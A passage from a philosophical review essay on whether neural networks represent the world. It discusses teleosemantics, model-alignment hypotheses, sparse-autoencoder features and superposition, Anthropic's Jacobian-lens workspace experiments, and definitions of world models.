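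Williams explains the difference with an imaginary case. Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first and most still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" now fails at naming the capital but still succeeds at predicting what people write.

Williams thinks that training determines a model's task. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, so a false continuation counts as a success if it is common in the text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which reviewers compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams argues that this process selects against false answers because they are false, so producing true answers becomes one of the model's tasks. A model with only pre-training might still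 represent the real capitals as a step towards its prediction, for example by starting from the true answer and adjusting it to imitate a writer who is bad at geography.

The two kinds of training probably differ less than this suggests. Reviewers reward answers they believe, so those who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw", but their beliefs are usually true. Similarly, most people who wrote the pre-training text wrote "Warsaw" because it is the capital, much as the labellers wrote "cow" because they saw cows. Human feedback favours truth more directly, especially when reviewers check the answers, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

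Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, is sceptical for another reason. He holds that human feedback mainly controls a model's output and does not significantly alter its internal representations, and he points out that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without such feedback. This doesn't refute Williams, because on a historical theory a state can gain a function without changing its form. Feedback might leave a state unchanged because that state leads to true answers. But one would have to show this for the state in question, not just that the model received human feedback.

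Williams proposes a direct test in which researchers would adjust the activations in one layer to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely. Separately, they would adjust them to fit the pairs that are most common in text, which might include Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. If the first adjustment improved performance more, that would be evidence that the model exploits the match between its activations and the world. Performance should be measured by the probability the model assigns to the text if it has only been pre-trained, and by the truth of its outputs if it has also been trained with human feedback. In an earlier experiment on models' maps of space, researchers made the first kind of adjustment, but Williams notes that they did not try the second.

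### How could representation begin?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics and several other theories of mind can't explain how a system without representations first comes to have them. Wu distinguishes a statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data as embeddings do, from a "content-manipulable representation", which has three further features. It is directed at a target. Later operations on it are sensitive to what it is about, not merely to its position in a statistical space. It can also be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer.

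Wu objects that teleosemantics explains what a state represents when other processes already use that state to guide behaviour, but doesn't explain how such processes arose. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but thinks that this organised use does. According to Wu, Shea's theory has the same problem, because it applies only to states in a suitable architecture. If we explain that architecture with earlier representations, we have to explain those too, and so on without end.

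Trained networks are a useful test of this argument because we can observe the whole training process. The cow network starts with random weights. By the end of training, its later layers depend on the cow unit in a way that reduces errors. We can describe each step in arithmetic without assuming that the unit is about anything. A supporter of Shea could say that the dependence came first, and that the unit acquired content when feedback preserved the dependence because it reduced errors. Wu generally answers such proposals by saying that a physical description doesn't explain why the states it describes count as representations. This is a reason to ask for a justification of Shea's theory of content, but it doesn't show that the theory assumes content from the start.

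The third mark is harder for networks to meet. If the empty meadow had appeared during training, the error signal would have corrected the false alarm. After training, nothing in the network detects the mistake, and only the people who check its answers can. By Wu's standard, a system that kept learning from its errors would be a better candidate for having representations.

Wu uses language models as an illustration and doesn't claim to prove that they lack representations. The evidence Wu cites suggests that models do worse when the usual statistical cues don't match the logic of a task, as one would expect of a system that has only statistical encodings. But the experiments on language models date from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker. People also reason less reliably about unfamiliar material, so such failures can't by themselves show that a system has no representations.

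### Agreement between models

All these theories examine one system at a time. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence in the agreement between systems. They propose that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models are supposed to recover the world that casts them.

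Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories are getting closer to the truth. This makes the hypothesis a useful test case for scientific realism. If a model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text arrive at the same structure, a natural explanation is that the structure exists in the world and both models learned it.

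To measure agreement, they took Wikipedia images with their captions, and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image i, they listed the k images with the closest activations in the vision model, Sᵢ. For its caption, they listed the k captions with the closest activations in the language model, Tᵢ. The alignment score is the average overlap between the two lists:

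m = (1/n) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of image–caption pairs. If k is 10 and the two lists for a picture of a cow have three items in common, that picture contributes 0.3. Identical lists for every picture would give a score of 1. The measure uses only the lists of neighbours, so it doesn't require translation between the two sets of activations.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it tended to align with the vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. The highest alignment between language and vision was only about 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. This is still far above chance, since the expected score for a pair of layers with unrelated activations is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with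 ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

They suggest three reasons for the trend. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. In this world, learners of a certain type give two observations a and b a similarity of

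K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If cows and grass turn up together four times as often as chance would predict, K is log 4, or about 1.4. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Pictures of cows and grass then go together exactly as often as descriptions of them do, so a learner with pictures and a learner with descriptions will arrive at the same similarities.

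Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. It is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, more detailed captions produced better alignment, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem.

The derivation is also limited in a way that better captions can't fix, because K depends only on how often events occur together, not on what they are. A quite different world whose events had the same pattern of frequencies would produce the same similarities.

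### What survived recalibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a model's width and depth can both inflate measures of similarity between models. Width is the number of units in a layer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. Its score for completely unrelated activations is above zero and rises with the ratio of units to inputs. Depth can inflate scores because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

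To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption went with which image and calculated the similarity again. They repeated this hundreds of times and found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and otherwise it is zero. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When the reported score was the best match between any two layers, they also took the best match in each shuffle.

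They applied this method to 204 pairs of language and vision models, but used fewer pairs for the slowest measures. The table shows how strongly alignment correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities of all pairs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | Similarities of all pairs, with a standard correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
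| Procrustes | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | Lists of neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA (k = 10) | Similarities of shared neighbours only | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend in the global measures became much weaker but did not disappear, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. The trend in the neighbour measures hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues also found that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. Their revised claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They say it refines the Platonic version without refuting it.

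Landau and Keren describe this result as the disappearance of many alignment effects, which makes it sound more damaging than it was. All 204 pairs of models remained significantly more similar than chance, on both global and local measures. The growth of global similarity in better models mostly disappeared, but the results on the measure that Huh and colleagues mainly relied on held up. They had chosen that measure partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early attempts, and they thought the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates, for example, might not matter.

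The correction weakens the step from the evidence to the hypothesis, since two models of the same reality would presumably agree on more than which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Plato to Aristotle* by arranging criteria of agreement in a lattice, a partial ordering from weaker to stronger. The convergence proposed in the Platonic hypothesis is at the top, and the overlap between neighbours is near the bottom. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among models that predict how a visual scene will change, with limits that depend on their design.

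### Why agreement doesn't fix content

Landau and Keren's main objection would stand even if every measure had survived. Similarity scores compare the states of one model with those of another, whereas content is a relation between states and what they are about. Suppose a second network, of a different design, learns from the same photographs of cows on grass. The two networks might have almost identical lists of neighbours, and both might respond to the empty meadow. Their alignment score would be the same whether they were correctly representing grass or mistakenly representing a cow. Landau and Keren would work out what the shared structures represent by looking at the tasks the activations serve and the later parts of the model that use them.

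A defender could reply that agreement between language models and vision models can't come from a patch of green pixels, because the language model was never trained on pixels. This does rule out contents that belong to only one medium, and it is the best reason to take the cross-modal results seriously. But the same interests guide what people photograph and what they write about. If people mostly photograph and describe cows on grass, both kinds of model can learn the same biased association between cows and grass.

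*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The idealised derivation partly answers this objection, because two models can both approach the same pattern of similarities, K. But K only summarises which events occur together, which is much less than "reality" suggests.

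Huh and colleagues leave room for this modest reading in their original paper. They present the derivation as one candidate for what the models converge on. They say that an "event" could be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, and add in a footnote that the joint distribution of these indices could itself be the Platonic reality. Landau and Keren also recognise a modest version, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This version leaves open what that structure ultimately is. They object to the stronger version, which the comparison with convergent realism encourages.

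On the modest reading, the hypothesis claims only that models converge on the statistics of observations. This is more plausible, but it no longer supports scientific realism. A physicist who doubts that quarks are real could accept it and still see no reason to believe in quarks.

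## Features as the units of representation

Asking what the cow unit represents assumes that a single unit is the right part of the network to examine, but in large networks it often isn't. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, therefore look for other internal parts that could represent things, and call these parts features. Many claims about what a language model represents are now claims about its features, so it matters whether those features were in the model before anyone looked for them.

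### A state of the network or a property of the world

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses "feature" for both vehicles and contents within the space of a page. It formally defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Shortly afterwards, it suggests thinking of a feature as "any measurable property or characteristic of a phenomenon".

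Mixing the two meanings produces bad arguments, such as this one:

1. A feature can't be broken down into simpler factors.
2. Being Albert Einstein is one of the model's features.
3. So being Albert Einstein can't be broken down into simpler factors.

The conclusion is false, since Einstein was a scientist, was born in Germany and was famous. Step 1 is about vehicles and step 2 is about a content. The reverse argument is that being Einstein combines simpler properties, so the model's state for Einstein must be a mixture that a better method would separate. This argument is more tempting but just as bad, because a simple vehicle can have a complex content. For example, the single word "bachelor" means an unmarried man.

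### Directions and superposition

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a unit in an image network that responds strongly to cat heads, car bodies, and bees. Interpretability researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Its content might be the strange disjunction cat-or-car-or-bee. Alternatively, the unit may be a component shared by several patterns of activation, each with its own content, rather than a vehicle itself.

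Many researchers prefer the second explanation and describe a layer's activations h as a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ

Each direction dᵢ is a fixed pattern across the units, and xᵢ is the strength of feature i for the current input. The equation alone rules out almost nothing, because any list of n numbers is a weighted sum of n suitable directions, such as those of the individual units. It becomes a substantive hypothesis when researchers add that only a few strengths are nonzero for any one input, and that later layers respond to each strength separately.

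The superposition hypothesis adds that there are more features than units. A small example shows how this could work. Take a layer with two units and three features, A, B and C, whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

d_A = (1, 0), d_B = (−½, √3/2), d_C = (−½, −√3/2)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which here is −½ for every pair. A later layer reads off a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The result is the feature's own strength minus half the total strength of the other two. The layer then sets negative readings to zero.

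| Strengths of A, B, C | Readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly. When two features are equally strong, the threshold recovers the right two, but at half strength. A feature disappears if its strength is at most half the others' combined strength, so all three cancel out when they are equally strong.

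The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rare. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, but if each is present half the time, more than half of those inputs contain two or three. In larger layers the overlaps can be much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

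Bereska and Gavves describe small networks that Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained to compress five features into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, spread around a circle. Superposition can therefore arise from ordinary training. The experimenters knew what the features were because they had generated the inputs from five numbers, but nobody has such a list of features for a language model.

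A model can represent some content using more than one direction. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so a position on the circle, rather than a single direction, represents the day.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers look for the unknown directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first. In its basic form, the procedure has five steps:

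1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations h at one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Turn each h into a longer list of strengths, f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e). ReLU is the threshold from the example above, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Rebuild the activations as a weighted sum of directions, ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is one feature direction, with its length fixed at 1. Together the directions make up the dictionary.
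4. Calculate the loss, L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features.
5. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to lower the average loss, as in any other training.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the value of λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than units allows many exact descriptions of the same state. In the example with three features, the directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same h. The penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favors the first, which is correct here.

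The same penalty can favour a wrong answer. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "cow" and "brown", and both have strength 1 for a brown cow. Describing this state with two features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "brown cow" direction halfway between the two directions needs a strength of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.4λ. If most cows in the data are brown, an autoencoder with room for another direction can lower its loss by adding "brown cow", even though the network built the state from two parts.

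These steps don't give a direction a meaning. To label a feature, researchers usually read the passages where it is strongest, or have a language model read them, and describe what the passages share. They may then check how well the description predicts the feature's strength on new text. This method relies on correlation, so it can't distinguish a feature for cows from a feature for grass if the two always occur together. Other researchers look at which words the direction makes the model more likely to write. The two kinds of evidence can suggest different labels. For example, a feature that is strong inside brackets and makes a closing bracket more likely could be labelled "text in brackets" or "close the bracket soon".

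### The case that features are discovered

The best-known evidence is that changing a feature's strength often changes the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label suggests. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model produced statements that it was the bridge. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder used to find the feature was trained only on text. This response to images would be hard to explain if the feature merely picked out a group of similar passages.

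Similar features also appear in different models. Lan and colleagues (2024) paired features from different language models by how closely their activations correlated. The relations among the paired features' directions were more similar across models than chance would predict. Like other agreement between models, this is evidence of shared structure, but it does not establish what that structure is about.

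A more controlled test of steering appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They didn't use an autoencoder to choose the directions. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to the activations at one position in a text affects the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

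J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues then multiplied J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, which gave them one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The further a state lies along the "spider" direction, the more likely the model is, on average, to write "spider" now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the exchange produced the expected answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and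 Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction might have contained some of the answer "6", so the directions for the answers were also swapped as a check. Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, as one would expect if the model used the animal to work out the number.

They also tested whether the lens directions matter more than other directions. For 90 prompts, they estimated the state for the unspoken concept by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. They split this estimate into a part made from at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the estimate's variance. Swapping the lens part gave the expected answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also held the relevant lens components at their original values,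 so that later layers couldn't put the new concept back there, success with the remainder fell to 6 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions, since its answers changed as we would expect if the directions had the proposed content. It is weaker evidence that the directions are the model's own units. In the example with three features, pushing the state in the direction opposite to A reliably turns on B and C together, although "opposite to A" isn't one of the features. The vocabulary also determines the number of directions in the lens, exactly one per token, so a concept such as prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, has to appear as "prompt" and "injection".

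### The case that features are partly imposed

When researchers give an autoencoder a larger dictionary, a feature often splits into several narrower ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with a layer of 512 units. A dictionary of 512 features contained one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 contained three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. The method does not determine which number of features is right.

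Features can also be split in another way. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a first. It decomposed a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. These have simpler contents, but the model may never use them separately when it processes text about Einstein. Only an experiment on the model itself could show whether it does. If it doesn't, the original direction may be the better unit.

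Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether repeating the procedure gives the same result. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same model, changing only the autoencoder's random initial weights, and matched features across runs by the similarity of their directions. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on one layer of the open language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They found disagreement between runs in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent than a popular newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

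A defender could reply that the model has many more than 131,000 features and that each run finds a different sample of them. This fits the result and would explain why features from different runs can all look sensible, but it also means that no single dictionary lists all the model's features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

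In another test, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated labelling system scored the resulting features about as highly as those from trained models. Text contains many regularities, and some of them survive processing by random weights, so a feature that responds to one particular word would score well in either kind of network. High label scores are therefore poor evidence that training produced a feature. This result doesn't weaken the evidence from the steering experiments, since an untrained model gives no sensible answers for steering to change.

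The evidence on the two sides mostly concerns different claims, and the claims are compatible. Steering shows that some directions carry content that the model uses. Splitting and disagreement between runs show that a list of directions also depends on the dictionary's size, the penalty and the starting weights.

### Is there one true decomposition?

Splitting is a problem only if a network has a single correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues find this assumption in phrases such as Bereska and Gavves's "the true, disentangled features" and in another review's aim of carving networks "at their joints". They think the assumption has gone largely unexamined and affects how researchers interpret their results.

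Williams and colleagues draw their alternative from the philosophy of biology. A biologist can study an ecosystem, an organism, an organ, a cell or a molecule, and no level is the only real one. An account of a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, but explaining how the neuron fires requires a further mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes may require different and even cross-cutting models. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a model's output may not be the best for detecting deception.

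This view easily accommodates base64, since one feature for the whole format is compatible with three for its varieties, just as an organ is compatible with its cells. The results of Paulo and Belrose are harder to accommodate. Their dictionaries were the same size, came from the same activations, and differed only in their random starting weights. The dictionaries therefore do not describe different levels, and researchers have no purpose for which one set of starting weights is better than another. A pluralist can say that either dictionary will do if both are equally useful, but then the features that appear in only one of them are a doubtful basis for saying what the model represents.

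Under pluralism, the choice of dictionary can also affect whether a network's state counts as an error. Suppose one dictionary describes the cow network with a "cow" feature and another with a "cow on grass or empty meadow" feature. When the network sees an empty meadow, its state misrepresents the scene according to the first label and represents it correctly according to the second. If both dictionaries are equally good, either the network's training must determine which content the state has, as teleosemantics proposes, or there is no fact about whether the network misrepresented the meadow.

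A decomposition still has to pass tests whose results the researcher doesn't control. In the experiment with 90 prompts, a small part of the state redirected the answer more than twice as often as the large remainder, and choosing a different explanatory purpose could not have reversed that result. The choice of method did affect where the researchers drew the line between the two parts. Gurnee and colleagues note that the model's activations have fewer dimensions than there are lens directions, so a state can be written as a combination of those directions in more than one way. They therefore limit the number of directions they use, usually to 25, and call the limit somewhat arbitrary.

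### When every element stands for something

A much stronger demand is that every element of a model should stand for something in what it models. These elements include the model's variables, the relations between them, and its parameters. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model that meets this demand elementwise representational.

They illustrate the idea with a researcher, Laura, who predicts Portuguese pupils' grades in mathematics from their grades in Portuguese, both out of 20. Her simple linear model is

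predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The model predicts 10.46 for a pupil with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55. The strength of the association is 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Laura can read 10.46 and 0.77 as estimates about the pupils, provided the model's assumptions hold.

Laura then trains a three-layer network on all the available information about the pupils. Its average squared error on new pupils is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the linear model. But a high value for one of the network's weights may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights. The linear model's numbers have clear meanings because Laura chose a form that gives them those meanings, which nobody did for the network's weights.

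Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that closer study will let us assign meanings to individual units. Units often respond to several concepts, and changing a unit generally doesn't have the effect one would expect from its supposed concept. Some training methods, such as dropout, discourage units from specialising. Freiesleben and colleagues propose treating the network as representing its subject only as a whole, and learning about the subject from the network's outputs. For example, to find how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades, Laura can average the network's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade. In her data, the relation is strong only for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, and there are too few pupils outside that range to draw firm conclusions.

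Their scepticism about individual weights and units still looks right. But they also call the analysis of single model elements "hopeless", whereas the experiments with lens directions show that changing some patterns across units has the expected effect. A few useful directions don't make a language model elementwise representational, because most of its weights and activations still have no content of their own.

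Elementwise representation differs from the assumption of one true decomposition. A network could have a unique correct set of features, each spread over thousands of units, while no single weight stood for anything. Those features could also represent only patterns in text, and nothing in the world the text describes. Pluralists deny that there is a unique correct set, but they can still say that particular directions have contents. Neuro-representationalism, with its one symbol per scientific entity, is closer to the elementwise view. Neither evidence for features in superposition nor evidence that a network as a whole predicts well supports that view.

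### A workspace for words

Gurnee and colleagues make the larger claim that lens directions serve a function in language models similar to that of the shared workspace in global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which many of these processes can read it. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few lens directions at a time.

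The most informative experiments separate tasks that depend on the J-space from tasks that don't. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, and the experimenters swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a question about it. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

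The exchange changed only one vehicle, the "Spanish" feature. The model went on using the information that the passage was in Spanish, so some other state must still have carried it. The loss of the feature therefore doesn't show that the model represented the passage as French. In the content sense, "the Spanish feature" doesn't refer to a single part of the network.

In a broader test, the experimenters removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step the model did not write out, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive hardly changed. Yet the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

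Measuring its capacity also requires distinguishing vehicles from contents. About 25 lens directions are typically active at once, far more than the three or four items that people are usually thought to hold in working memory. But vocabularies contain separate entries such as "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", which may all have the same content. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six were detectable at a time across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

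Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare these results with the theory of the brain's workspace they helped develop. They see close parallels in reportability, selectivity, wide influence and flexible use. They also list differences. Their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, but lens directions share their units with everything else the layer encodes. Loops between brain areas also sustain activity in the brain's workspace. A language model instead passes information through its layers in one direction for each token and can loop only by reading its own output.

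They also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The Anthropic team tested this by blending the input codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations were close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This resembles ignition, but a network that has to settle on one country to continue the sentence might develop such a switch even without a workspace.

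In *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. The second is that those representations also form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The third is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive the same information. They find strong support for the first claim but want more evidence for a unified stream. The lens selects directions that influence future words, so their wide influence may partly reflect how they were selected.

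Some claims in the comparison depend on neuroscience more than others. The measurements don't depend on it, although global workspace theory suggested which experiments to run. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" would change the answer even if the theory were false. Whether the J-space counts as a workspace depends on what the theory requires of one, and Gurnee and colleagues say they found many of the functions but only some of the architecture. Inferring consciousness from a workspace depends on the theory being true of people. Dehaene and Naccache accept the theory and hold that being conscious of something is the same as its entering the workspace. Butlin and colleagues regard the theory as contested and are highly uncertain whether language models have any subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

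The paper is a clear example of deep learning researchers using a theory of the brain to interpret a network. But the theory is about how information becomes available for speech and reasoning, not about whether people perceive the world directly.

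## World models inside networks

When researchers say that a network has a world model, they usually mean that it has learned how a whole environment is laid out or how it changes, not just that one of its features stands for something. The idea comes from psychology. In 1943, Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events, so that a person can try out an action in thought before taking it.

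In research on networks, the phrase has at least three meanings:

- Predictor: a component that engineers build and train to predict the next state of an environment.
- Mirror: an internal state that matches the current state of the environment, whether or not anyone planned for it.
- Matching behaviour: outputs that one would expect from a system with a correct model.

A system can have one of these without the others. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. The program would behave perfectly, but it seems unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. A network might also have an accurate internal map and still take wrong turns.

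Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "world model". Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) still ask what counts as one in their long survey, *World Models*. Some researchers mean a learned rule for how states follow from actions, together with a predictor of reward. Others mean a general-purpose simulator that can also work out what would have happened under different circumstances. Much of the dispute over whether networks have world models arises because people use evidence for world models in one sense to argue about them in another.

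### A model built on purpose

The best-known predictor comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, who divided a game-playing agent into a large world model and a small controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the parts. An encoder compresses each frame of the game into a short list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict the next list. The controller chooses the actions. In the survey by Zidan and colleagues, the general form of such a model is

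p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state s and the action a.

The controller was the first to pass the usual threshold for solving a car-racing benchmark. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) also describes a controller for another game, VizDoom, that was trained entirely inside the environment the world model generated. That controller then worked in the real game without further training.

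The designers decided where to put this world model, so no experiment is needed to find it. Knowing its location does not establish whether its states mirror the game, and Li and colleagues note that such a network need not contain a world model in their sense. MuZero, a later system from DeepMind, learns to predict only the quantities that matter for planning, so its model can leave out most of what a player would see.

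Ha and Schmidhuber call the generated environment a "hallucinated dream", which sounds like the thesis that people experience only the brain's model of the world. Some writers on the brain hold something like that thesis. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites Changeux and Connes, who argue that brain-generated models mediate our access to reality, and Evers, who describes us as in a sense "prisoners of our brains". During training, the VizDoom controller received only the model's output, but that was because the engineers had disconnected the game. A controller can also choose which button to press without perceiving anything. The experiment shows that a predictor can replace an environment well enough for training, but not whether a creature connected to its surroundings perceives them or perceives its model.

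### Two routes from the world to the model

The definition by Li and colleagues concerns the mirror meaning. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions and ask only whether a network's activations contain the present state of the world. The table applies the definition to their example of a robot vacuum cleaner and to the network trained on Amazon reviews in which Radford and colleagues found a unit for sentiment.

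| Symbol | Meaning | Robot vacuum cleaner | Review network |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The world behind the data | A living room with the robot in it | Reviewers and their feelings |
| α | The observation function | The camera | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | The input | A picture of the room | The text so far |
| f₁ | The first part of the network | From the picture to the activations | From the text to the activations |
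| Z | The activations it produces | Activations in a middle layer | Activations in a middle layer |
| f₂ | The rest of the network | From the activations to the output | From the activations to the output |
| Y | The output | Commands to the motors | The next character |
| M | The model | The robot's place on a floor plan | The reviewer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | The function from the world to the model | Marking the robot on the plan | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
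| g | The function from the activations to the model | A linear probe, say | Reading the activation of one unit |

The activations contain the model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The right-hand side applies α, then f₁, then g. The two sides of the equation are two routes from the living room to the floor plan. On the first, someone measures where the robot is and marks it on the plan. On the second, the camera takes a picture, the first part of the network processes it, and g computes a position from the activations. If the robot is 2 metres from the left wall and 3 metres from the door, both routes must give (2, 3), and they must agree wherever the robot goes, though in practice a good approximation is enough.

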